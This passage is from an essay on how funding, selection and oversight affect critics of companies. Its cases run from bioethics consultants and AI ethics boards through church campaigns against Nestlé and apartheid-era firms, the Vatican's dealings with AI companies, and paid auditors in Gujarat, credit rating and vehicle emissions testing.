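The task force had its own conflict of interest. Brian counted seven of its ten members who had consulted for drug or biotechnology companies, and Elliott counted eight. Elliott reported in the London Review of Books that the authors "felt no need" to say which companies had paid them or how much, although the journal's policy asked them to. Zoloth herself has called it "extremely important" for ethicists to disclose their clients. In *Who Will Watch the Watchers?*, a commentary in the same issue of the journal, Youngner and Arnold (2002) called the publication a troubling moment for the field.

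Elliott's friends told him they had stopped unethical practices inside companies but could not describe them because they had signed confidentiality agreements. He added that he had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticised its funder. There was at least one possible exception, since Boyce had reported in 2001 that researchers at Caplan's centre were about to publish findings critical of deCODE, a genetics company that was paying them to study its work in Iceland. Theirs was a funded academic study that they could publish, whereas a consultant who had signed a confidentiality agreement could have reached the same conclusions without anyone learning of them.

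Attempts to measure the influence of this money have been largely inconclusive. Brian describes a 2008 study by Sharp and colleagues that found only five of 460 research articles in bioethics journals acknowledged industry funding. The study relied on what authors chose to disclose. It also covered only articles that report data, about 5% of what the field publishes, so it left out nearly all the articles that argue for a moral conclusion, the kind a company would have most reason to pay for.

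### Munich, Google and Brussels

In the late 2010s, AI companies began to recruit ethicists in much the same ways. In January 2019 Facebook announced that it would give the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years to start an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. The university said the institute would be independent, and its researchers could choose their projects and publish the results. That December the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Facebook was to pay in yearly instalments and could stop without giving a reason. Under the contract, the university also needed Facebook's consent to replace the institute's director, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge.

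Lilly's cheque was a small part of the Hastings Center's funding, but the Munich institute started with Facebook as its main funder, at about $1.5 million a year. By the formula for an NGO's reserves, the institute would have needed roughly $1.1 million in savings to survive a sudden withdrawal, and a new institute has none. Its staff would have had reason to consider Facebook's reaction even if the company never vetoed a project. Facebook could have removed both problems at no extra cost by making a single payment at the start and letting the university alone choose the director.

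On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external advisory council on the ethics of its AI work, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. The council was to meet four times that year. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, soon withdrew. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

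The employees influenced Google more in those ten days than the council did, because Google needed their work and did not need the council's consent to anything. If the council had survived, Google would still have chosen its members, and could have closed it over advice it disliked as quickly as it did over an unwelcome member.

The European Commission's expert group on AI shows that a public body can also seat ethicists with little effect. In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 members, many of them from companies, to write ethical guidelines. When the guidelines came out in April 2019, one member, the University of Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group had only four ethicists. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as weapons that choose their own targets and state scoring of citizens.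 Other members objected to the term, and the final text used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called the process ethics washing, which means using ethical debate to delay binding rules.

Adding more ethicists to the group might not have saved the red lines, since ethicists disagree with one another and the group worked by compromise. Metzinger thought the guidelines were better than anything the United States or China had produced. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, went further than the expert group had been willing to go on social scoring by banning some kinds of it, though the act exempts military systems.

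### Company ties among researchers

These cases might be exceptions, so Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked for ties across whole departments. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), they examined the public CVs of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could establish the funding of 83, of whom 48 (58%) had received money from large technology companies. The share among all 135 could be from 36% to 74%, depending on the other 52. They also looked at 33 academics who had written about AI ethics. The share with company funding was again 58%, but it rose to 97% when they counted every financial tie, including past jobs and internships.

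The 97% figure counts a professor who once spent a summer at Microsoft as a student the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google. The study covered four leading universities in a field where nearly everyone has worked with industry at some point, and it did not test whether people with ties reached different conclusions. It does show that a committee looking for an AI ethicist with no company ties would have had very few candidates at these universities. Such a committee would do better to ask about the size and date of each tie.

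Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied a neighbouring field in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026). They compared papers on social media in leading journals with public records of their authors' earlier funding, collaborations and jobs. About half of the papers had disclosable ties to industry, and most of those ties were not disclosed. The ties were concentrated in a fairly small group of scientists with long relationships with the companies. Undisclosed ties were also common among the papers' editors and reviewers. This is much stronger evidence than Sharp's count of voluntary disclosures.

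Papers with industry ties also tended to focus less on the effects of the platforms' own design. Company money may have steered researchers away from that subject, or companies may prefer to work with people who study something else, such as the behaviour of users. Either way, readers of those journals learn less about the companies' choices. The study concerns social media, and its percentages may not hold for AI ethics.

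### What made companies listen

Brian reports a survey by Mark Frankel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in which ten of eleven biotechnology companies said they had put ethicists' advice into company policy. Frankel also surveyed 21 consultants, who rated their own usefulness at eight out of ten on average, though a third did not know whether or how the company had used their advice. Both samples are small, and companies that had ignored their ethicists had little reason to reply.

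The clearest case of a company changing course is Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police. Its AI ethics board, made up largely of academics and other outsiders, published reports, and in 2019 Axon accepted its advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. In 2022 a majority of the board advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine members resigned and publicly explained why, and Axon paused the project. The wider outcry may have mattered as much as the resignations, but the members' earlier reports made it hard to dismiss them as opponents of all police technology.

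McGee's resignation achieved less. He kept his letter private for nine months, and the company's guidelines were secret, so outsiders could hardly judge who was right. Axon's board had published enough for people to understand what the company was rejecting. Resigning is much easier for a professor with tenure than for a consultant who lives on fees or the staff of an institute with one funder. But a member can resign only once, and the company may fill the seat with someone more agreeable, so the threat to resign is most useful before anyone carries it out.

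If a company had to respond to its board, members would have some influence without having to leave. None of the boards on embryo research had this guarantee. Meta, Facebook's parent company, accepted such a duty for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post and includes several academics. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts. It must also reply publicly to the board's wider recommendations and give its reasons if it rejects one. Meta funds the board through a trust, which makes it harder to cut off the money after an awkward ruling.

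An ethicist who is offered a seat should ask for the board's terms in writing and for permission to publish them. The terms should let members raise their own questions, guarantee any pay for a fixed period, set a deadline for the company to reply to advice, and allow members who leave to explain why. A company that wants real criticism gives up little by agreeing, since it can still reject the advice. If it refuses, the ethicist can publish the same advice in a journal, where the company can still read it.

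## Churches as critics: shareholding, boycott and negotiation

A church that turns against a company can sell a block of shares and lead many customers to stop buying from it, which puts more pressure on the company than an ethicist's resignation from its board. The church usually doesn't depend on the company, because its money comes from its members and from endowments that may be centuries old, and it doesn't owe its moral authority to any company.

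This protection has gaps. A church in a tobacco-growing county depends on donations from tobacco farmers. An endowment's manager may buy shares in the companies that the bishops criticise. A large gift can also leave a religious institution free to criticise one industry but not another. Roewe (2026) reports in *Why is AI company Anthropic helping launch Pope Leo XIV's encyclical?* that the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic institution, has a $50.8 million grant to develop a faith-based ethical framework for AI. The money comes from the Lilly Endowment, a foundation funded with shares in the drug company Eli Lilly. An ethicist at Notre Dame can criticise AI companies without offending the donor, but might hesitate to criticise drug prices.

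Companies also want to be seen with churches. A bishop who shares a platform with a chief executive makes the executive look more trustworthy, even if the bishop's speech is critical.

### The Nestlé boycott

In the 1970s, makers of infant formula gave free samples to new mothers in poor countries. By the time the samples ran out, the mothers' milk had often dried up. Families then diluted the powder to make it last, or mixed it with dirty water, and thousands of babies died, according to *Nestle Boycott*, a 1989 article in Sojourners, a Christian magazine that supported the campaign against the companies.

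Churches first acted as shareholders, pressing formula makers to change their marketing through the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), where churches and religious orders coordinate their shareholdings. A shareholder resolution on such a subject almost never wins, but managers have to answer it in front of the other shareholders. In April 1976 an order of nuns, the Sisters of the Precious Blood, sued the drug company Bristol-Myers over its promotion of formula. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Action for Corporate Accountability*, a guide to the campaigners' archive, credits the suit with bringing the issue to public attention in the United States.

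Nestlé, the largest producer, was harder to reach in this way because it was a Swiss company and so not covered by American rules on shareholder resolutions. In July 1977 a group based at the University of Minnesota's Catholic student centre launched a boycott instead. The National Council of Churches endorsed the boycott in November 1978, according to EBSCO. By 1980 it had spread to six more countries, and a single committee negotiated for 49 organisations, so Nestlé could not easily settle with the mildest of them and ignore the rest.

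Campaigners also lobbied the World Health Organization (WHO), which adopted a marketing code in May 1981. Only the United States voted against it. The code called for an end to advertising and free samples, but it was voluntary until a country wrote it into law, and by the end of 1983 only 25 of the WHO's 157 members had done so. The code still helped the churches, because they could now ask whether Nestlé was following published rules instead of arguing whether its marketing was immoral.

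The United Methodist Church, one of the largest Protestant denominations in the United States, set up a task force in 1980 to talk to the formula makers. The task force's chairman, the theologian Philip Wogaman, preferred negotiation to a boycott. Methodists were evidently divided, since the UM News article *United Methodists join boycott of Taco Bell* later listed Nestlé among the companies the church had boycotted.

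The boycott helped the negotiators, because Nestlé had good reason to make concessions to a denomination of more than nine million people that might otherwise fully support the boycott. But Nestlé could also use such talks to persuade other churches that a boycott was unnecessary. Sojourners reports that some churches and unions dropped out after Nestlé promised to follow the code, which weakened the boycott in its last stages.

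### The Muskie commission

In May 1982 Nestlé created the Nestlé Infant Formula Audit Commission to check whether the company was following the WHO code. Edmund Muskie, a former senator and secretary of state, chaired it, and the other members were clergy and scientists. The commission took formal complaints, heard both sides and issued decisions, but it could enforce them only through publicity (Harvard Crimson, 1983).

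According to McGraw Hill's *Nestlé*, a textbook case that draws partly on the company's own publications, the commission found that Nestlé's instructions to its sales staff were unclear in places and recommended changes, which Nestlé adopted that October. The commission had an advantage over the tobacco industry's research committee, whose backers had chosen both its members and its questions. Nestlé's opponents could bring their own complaints to the commission, and the WHO had written the standard.

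Campaigners still distrusted the commission. Nestlé paid all its costs, and according to Sojourners, the company's public relations staff released the commission's findings. The commission was also part of a Nestlé office in the United States that, according to the Minnesota Historical Society, existed to defuse the controversy and improve the company's image. A commission that mainly answers complaints also depends on others to find the abuses. Campaigners had to pay for their own investigators in dozens of countries, while the commission's costs were trivial for Nestlé.

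In *The Nestle Infant Formula Audit Commission as a Model*, Muskie and Greenwald (1986) called the commission "instrumental in settling the controversy". Muskie was judging his own work, and the McGraw Hill case gives more credit to UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. By late 1983 Nestlé and the boycott committee disagreed on four points about what the code required. UNICEF agreed to define the disputed terms, and some of its definitions went against both sides. The campaigners could accept these more easily than a ruling from a body that Nestlé paid for. In January 1984 Nestlé and the committee issued a joint statement, and the boycott formally ended that October.

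The United Church of Canada (1984) then thanked Nestlé and called it "the industry leader in compliance". It had only nine months of evidence for this, and Nestlé could go on quoting the praise however it behaved later. There was no real way to enforce the agreement, so it depended on the campaigners' monitoring. In 1985 the main American campaign group turned to nuclear weapons makers. The staff who wanted to keep watching the formula companies had to leave and start again, and later went into mediation with their old colleagues over a bequest meant for the formula work.

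This smaller group found Nestlé supplying hospitals and maternity wards with large amounts of free formula. On 4 October 1988, four years to the day after the first boycott ended, the group announced a new one (Multinational Monitor, 1988). Decades later, Access to Nutrition (2026), a foundation that rates food companies, still recorded 84 breaches by Nestlé in Indonesia, including 54 online advertisements and promotions. Nine of the 13 product labels it checked there also broke the rules.

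The first boycott changed Nestlé's written rules and helped produce an international code that campaigners still use. But the churches gave up the boycott, their main source of pressure, before they had paid for enough monitoring to know whether Nestlé would keep its promises.

### The Sullivan Principles

Leon Sullivan, the Baptist minister of a large Black congregation in Philadelphia, tried to influence companies from the inside. He joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and pressed it and other American companies to leave South Africa, where apartheid laws enforced racial segregation. By 1975 he had not persuaded any of them, according to The Harvard Crimson. He decided to ask for less, and in 1977 he published six principles for companies that stayed, including desegregated workplaces, equal pay for equal work and the promotion of Black staff. Twelve companies, including General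 Motors, signed at the start.

Signatories paid an annual fee of $1,200 to $8,400, depending on their worldwide sales (The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986)). The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded them each year and published the results. The companies were therefore paying for their own ratings, but they could not switch to a more lenient rater because only Arthur D. Little gave Sullivan grades. *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, a hostile report by the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, describes companies that spent over $100,000 on paperwork and still received a failing grade. Others refused to report or pay, and in 1983 the scheme dropped 30 of its 146 signatories.

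The bigger weakness was that the grades measured a company's treatment of its own staff and its spending on things like housing and schools, so a company could earn top marks while the government went on evicting Black families from their homes. In October 1985 the *List of Signatory Companies by Rating Category* put General Motors and IBM in the highest group, "Making Good Progress". Sullivan still sat on General Motors' board, so a critic could also point out that the scheme's founder helped to run one of its top-rated companies.

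Companies used the principles as a reason to stay. A spokesperson for Union Carbide, one of the first signatories, told Multinational Monitor that staying would bring more equality than "the largely symbolic act of withdrawing". Reid Weedon, a senior vice president of Arthur D. Little, told a Harvard audience that a company that left would lose all its leverage (The Harvard Crimson (1985)). He may have believed this, but his firm rated the companies and would have lost that work if they had left.

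In May 1985 Sullivan said he would call on all American companies to leave South Africa if apartheid had not ended within two years. In June 1987 he announced that his principles had failed to end apartheid, asked nearly 200 companies to withdraw within nine months and called for a US trade embargo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*. General Motors and IBM had announced the previous autumn that they would sell their South African businesses.

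For ten years Sullivan had given companies a respectable reason to stay in South Africa, and some Black workers got better pay and training in return. The deadline let him end his support without seeming to act on a whim. He was also harder to dismiss than campaigners who had wanted withdrawal from the start, because he had spent years trying the approach the companies preferred. He would have done better to set the deadline in 1977, when the companies needed his approval most.

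### The Church of England and Wonga

In July 2013 Justin Welby, the Archbishop of Canterbury, said the Church of England would put the payday lender Wonga out of business by helping credit unions compete with it. Almost at once, the *Financial Times* revealed that the Church had money in Wonga. The stake was worth about £75,000 out of a £5.5 billion fund. Welby called it "very embarrassing", according to VirtueOnline's *Church investments undermine Welby's tilt at Wonga*.

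The Church's ethical advisers recommended against investing in any company that earned more than 25% of its revenue from high-interest lending. Welby thought this limit was probably too high, but a lower one would not have kept the Church out of Wonga, which already exceeded the limit because high-interest loans were its whole business. The Church had invested in a venture capital firm, Accel Partners, which had put some of the money into Wonga, and the Church's rule was hard to apply to a fund that another firm managed.

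The Church also could not easily sell its share of the fund, so it still held the stake months later, after it had hired a firm to screen its investments (Civil Society's *Church of England appoints investment screening firm*). It eventually got out of the investment and said it had made no profit (Christian Today's *Church of England cuts ties with Wonga*).

Such a small stake can hardly have influenced the archbishop, who was attacking the company in public. The Church was independent in practice, and its stake did not make Wonga's loans any less expensive. But newspapers wrote about the Church's investments when Welby wanted them to write about interest rates. A church that plans to criticise a company should first check its own funds, including those that other people manage.

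### Exclusion and engagement

Churches have two main policies for shares in companies they disapprove of. They can exclude the company, or keep the shares and press the managers to change, which investors call engagement. The Church of England does both. In 2015 it excluded from its direct investments any company that earned more than 10% of its revenue from thermal coal or oil sands, according to the Ethical Investment Advisory Group's *Annual Review 2014/15* (2015).

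A percentage rule is simple to apply but can give odd results. A mining giant that gets 9% of its £10 billion in sales from coal passes, despite selling £900 million of it, while a small firm that sells only coal, worth £50 million, fails. The rule is better suited to avoiding companies that depend on coal than to reducing coal mining. After the Wonga affair, the advisory group wrote in its *Annual Review 2013/14* (2014) that critics wrongly assumed the aim was "a morally perfect portfolio".

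Engagement is harder to judge from outside because much of it happens in private. In 2005 the British Methodist Church's investment advisers decided they could not rule out holding Nestlé shares, because the company had responded to campaign pressure and talks with investors. They defended this approach in the Joint Advisory Committee on the Ethics of Investment's *A Review of Nestlé and Breast Milk Substitutes Marketing* (2015). Baby Milk Action, which runs the Nestlé boycott in Britain, said it had shown the committee that some of Nestlé's assurances were untrue. The committee's chair replied that the subject was highly technical and the committee lacked the resources to pursue it.

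That was an honest answer, but a church that can't check a company's assurances shouldn't offer them as a reason to hold its shares. Nestlé had also responded to confrontation. Baby Milk Action (2015) says the company stopped calling its formula the "natural start" for babies only after a shaming campaign at one of its own events in 2014. The boycotters have an interest in claiming the credit, but the Methodist committee had also listed campaign pressure among the influences on Nestlé.

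Engagement is more convincing with a deadline. In 2018 the Church of England's governing synod voted that by 2023 the Church should sell its shares in fossil fuel companies that were not on track to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement. In 2023 the Church's national investors judged that the big oil companies had fallen short and dropped Shell and BP, among others, which showed outsiders that the Church had meant what it said.

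### The Vatican and AI companies

In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, issued the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short list of principles such as transparency, inclusion and accountability. Microsoft and IBM signed at the launch, and Cisco joined later. Anthropic had not signed by May 2026, according to Roewe. The Rome Call resembles the Sullivan Principles but has no grades or deadline. Nobody is responsible for checking what signatories do, so a company can sign and mention the Vatican in its publicity without changing anything.

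The Vatican has criticised the industry more freely in its own documents. *Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025, warned about a few powerful companies controlling AI. On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching) on AI. In it he called for governments to regulate AI companies and again criticised the concentration of digital power.

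Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical. *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership* (McLellan, 2026) cites a Vatican source who said that outsiders did not usually take part and that the invitation expressed a wish to join the wider discussion of AI. In his speech, published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (Anthropic, 2026), Olah said that every frontier AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and he asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

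The encyclical denies that AI systems have experiences or feel joy or pain, whereas Anthropic treats the consciousness of its Claude models as an open question. Olah read an advance copy and proposed pulling out of the event, but decided to attend and voice his concerns, according to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting. Hale (2026), in *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical*, adds that Olah and his team privately urged the pope's advisers to take machine consciousness seriously.

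Hale, a Catholic commentator, credits the pope with holding his ground. The passage stayed in, but the encyclical is dated 15 May and Olah saw it only days before the launch, so the text was probably already final. A better test will be whether the Vatican softens its position on machine consciousness in later documents, and whether it gives reasons that outsiders can assess.

Anthropic had been courting religious thinkers since the autumn of 2025. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* investigation by Elizabeth Dias, describes private meetings with dozens of scholars from several faiths. The people consulted included an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The company wanted to get advice on the moral training of its models and to discuss whether they might be conscious.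 Many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research. One April evening an Anthropic leader took a group to an expensive restaurant, and Hale reports that the guests went home with a mug and a bound copy of the document setting out Claude's values.

Dias interviewed 20 people who had taken part. Many had arrived sceptical about AI consciousness and left ready to take it seriously, and a few were fully persuaded. Good evidence could have changed their minds, but so could the dinners, since even small gifts can sway people's judgement. The confidentiality agreements make it hard to tell which, because a scholar who found an unpublished result convincing can't show it to colleagues who might find a flaw.

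Anthropic had sensible reasons to ask for help. Scientific American quotes one adviser recalling that staff said the questions "have become too big for us". But advisers can end up judging their own work. Three Catholics contributed to the document on Claude's values: Bishop Paul Tighe, a senior Vatican official; Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley; and the ethicist Brian Patrick Green. Green later joined 13 other Catholic scholars in a court brief supporting Anthropic, after the US government cut ties with the company for refusing some military uses of its models. The Church had worried about autonomous weapons long before Anthropic existed, so Green's support looks more like prior agreement than influence. Still, if the Vatican ever wants to assess how Anthropic trains its models, it should ask someone other than these three.

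### Lending a good name

McGuire told reporters that it would be "morally reprehensible" for the Church to refuse the partnership that technology leaders had asked for. Ricky Manalo, a priest who has attended meetings between Catholic organisations and AI companies, warned against treating Olah's presence as a blessing on Anthropic. Both can be right, because a church can talk to a company without appearing beside it. Private talks do little harm to a church's standing, provided it can still criticise the company afterwards. A joint appearance does more harm, because people who never read the encyclical will remember seeing the two together.

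The Vatican got a fair exchange for that handshake. In front of cardinals and diplomats, a founder of a leading AI company admitted that the company's incentives could distort its judgement, and other critics can now quote him. The pope's criticisms of the industry stayed in the text. The Rome Call has served the Vatican less well, because its signatories were associated with the Vatican from the first day and have never had to show what they did to deserve it. The result for the clergy on Muskie's commission was in between. They secured clearer instructions for Nestlé's sales staff, but they also lent their names to a body that the company could cite whenever campaigners complained.

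A church that negotiates with a company also has to consider the critics outside the talks. When some churches accepted Nestlé's promises early, they weakened the boycott for those still boycotting. A church can limit this damage by agreeing with the campaigners beforehand on what the company must do, and by leaving any announcement of success to those who check whether the company has done it.

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo told a gathering of AI experts that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice (Associated Press, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*, 2026). Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, quotes him as saying that people must guide, change and "when necessary, reject" uses of AI.

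The Vatican could start by asking Microsoft, IBM and the other signatories of the Rome Call to report each year on what they have changed. It could publish the answers, invite outsiders to dispute them, and remove any company that doesn't reply. Sullivan ran a stricter scheme from a church in Philadelphia in the 1980s, and companies that wanted his approval completed the required forms.

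## Who picks and pays the inspector

Some critics inspect for a fee, such as an auditor who measures a factory's waste water, an agency that rates a company's bonds, or a garage that tests a car's exhaust. Somebody has to pay for this work, so the fee alone doesn't make an inspector dependent. Independence depends on who selects the inspector, who pays, whether the inspector's income varies with the result, and who checks the work. An inspector can be independent in one of these respects but not in another. The companies in Leon Sullivan's scheme paid for their own ratings but could not choose the rater, whereas Nestlé both set up and paid for the commission that audited its marketing.

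| Inspector | Who selects | Who pays | Does income depend on the result? | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditor in Gujarat, India | The plant | The plant | Yes, through rehiring | The regulator, in theory |
| The same auditor in a 2009–10 experiment | A lottery | A central pool | Only through a bonus for accuracy | Engineering colleges |
| Credit rating agency | The borrower | The borrower | Yes, through future business | Mostly investors, who learn of mistakes late |
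| Garage that tests exhausts in New York | The car's owner | The car's owner | Yes, through repair work | The state |
| Auditor of a US listed company | The company | The company | Yes, through rehiring | A public oversight board |
| Resident inspector at a US nuclear plant | The regulator | The regulator, which charges the plants | No | The regulator |

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor. As safeguards, auditors need a certificate, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose the certificate for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing one honestly cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

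Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233 to a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
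- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and always unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

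Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some plants audited under the old system, without telling the auditors. For airborne particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

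The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, emissions at plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Honest inspection had the most effect on these plants because the regulator was more likely to act on their results. It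 threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They found two clues, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Auditors in the new system reported sharply higher pollution at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. Under the old system, audit firms became more accurate after the colleges checked one of their plants.

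The bonus can't be the whole explanation, because auditors were already more truthful in the first year. It was also too small to cover the extra cost of honest work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making them up, while the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500 rupees. Auditors may have feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme.

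The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so the experiment did not test whether plants would pay into one. Gujarat's industry had already gone to court to abolish the audits. The colleges might also become friendlier with auditors over a longer period. Still, a tentative estimate puts the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

### What a repeat client is worth

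A simple sum shows why an inspector's next contract matters. Suppose an auditor charges 45,000 rupees and spends 40,000 on an honest audit, leaving a profit of 5,000. She finds that a plant is over the limit. Under Gujarat's rules she could audit it for two more years, which would bring in another 10,000 rupees of profit. Assume she has a 90% chance of keeping the client if she hides the fault and a 30% chance if she reports it. (These two chances are invented.)

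- If she hides the fault, her expected future profit is 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000 rupees.
- If she reports it, her expected future profit is 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000 rupees.

An auditor who reports the fault loses 6,000 rupees, more than she earned from the audit. But if a lottery assigns next year's auditors, she loses no money by reporting it, because her chance of getting any plant is the same whatever she writes.

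It gains her nothing either, and the plant could still offer her a small bribe. Suppose someone repeats one audit in five and the regulator fines an auditor 50,000 rupees for hiding a fault. The expected fine is 0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000 rupees.

| Who selects the auditor | Checks on one audit in five | Expected gain from hiding the fault (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | No | 6,000 |
| A lottery | No | 0 |
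| The plant | Yes | −4,000 |
| The plant, and her leniency attracts one new client for three years | Yes | 11,000 |
| A lottery | Yes | −10,000 |

Checks alone may not be enough to keep an auditor honest, because a reputation for leniency can bring her new clients. Each one is worth 15,000 rupees over three years, so she can afford the occasional fine. Assigning auditors by lottery makes that reputation worthless, which is why Duflo and colleagues expected random assignment and checks to work better together than apart.

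Laziness is harder to deter than favouritism. An auditor who invents all the readings saves 26,000 rupees, so at the same rate of checking, the fine would have to exceed 130,000 rupees to make this unprofitable.

### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this four-year gap to measure S&P's ratings against Moody's for corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

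When only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P began charging borrowers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved a borrower roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

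S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, so higher ratings aren't necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by borrowers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Borrowers' fees may have paid for better analysis.

Later evidence weakens this defence. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a fall to A− would have cost up to $225,000 a year. An agency with no interest in pleasing its client should ignore this difference in cost.

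A typical increase (one standard deviation) in the cost of a downgrade made the agencies about 26% less likely to issue one in any quarter. The effect was stronger for their most profitable clients. It also held when Herpfer and Maturana compared different periods of the same loan, so differences between borrowers can't easily explain it. The pattern continued after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and renewed their promises of quality, so the penalties evidently did little to change the agencies' interest in winning the next contract.

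Having investors pay for ratings again would not remove every conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond gains from a good rating. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings can be biased towards the interests of the investors who pay for them.

### Car emissions tests

In New York, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. The state sets the fee, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by being lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that loses a customer can also lose repair work worth much more than the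 test fee. One estimate put service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep at over $2,200 a year, about half of it gross profit.

The average pass rate was 93%, and each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, or about one more pass for every hundred cars that should fail. Bennett and colleagues have good evidence that competition caused the rise. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also did not affect the results for newer cars, whose tests are harder to rig.

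A much larger effect appears in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each local market. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used over 15 million inspections of older vehicles to study what happened when a new firm arrived. The overall pass rate at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions rose by about 5 points from 90%, so stations failed about half as many cars for emissions as before. Nearby air pollution rose by about 20%.

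The effect was strongest when a station that had no competitors got its first one. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had plenty of competition and could not become much less honest.

Chile also helps to separate two of the four arrangements. Drivers paid for the test before and after the new firm arrived, but they could take their cars to a competitor only afterwards. Paying the inspector seems to do much less harm when the payer can't also choose the inspector. Barahona and colleagues therefore propose a single operator for each area, which would win the contract by public tender at a fixed price. Alternatively, the government could assign each driver to a station and charge a tax for switching. Monopolies are usually criticized for providing worse service, and inspections did become 26% faster after a rival arrived, though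 this may be because stations were less thorough.

### The overseer of American auditors

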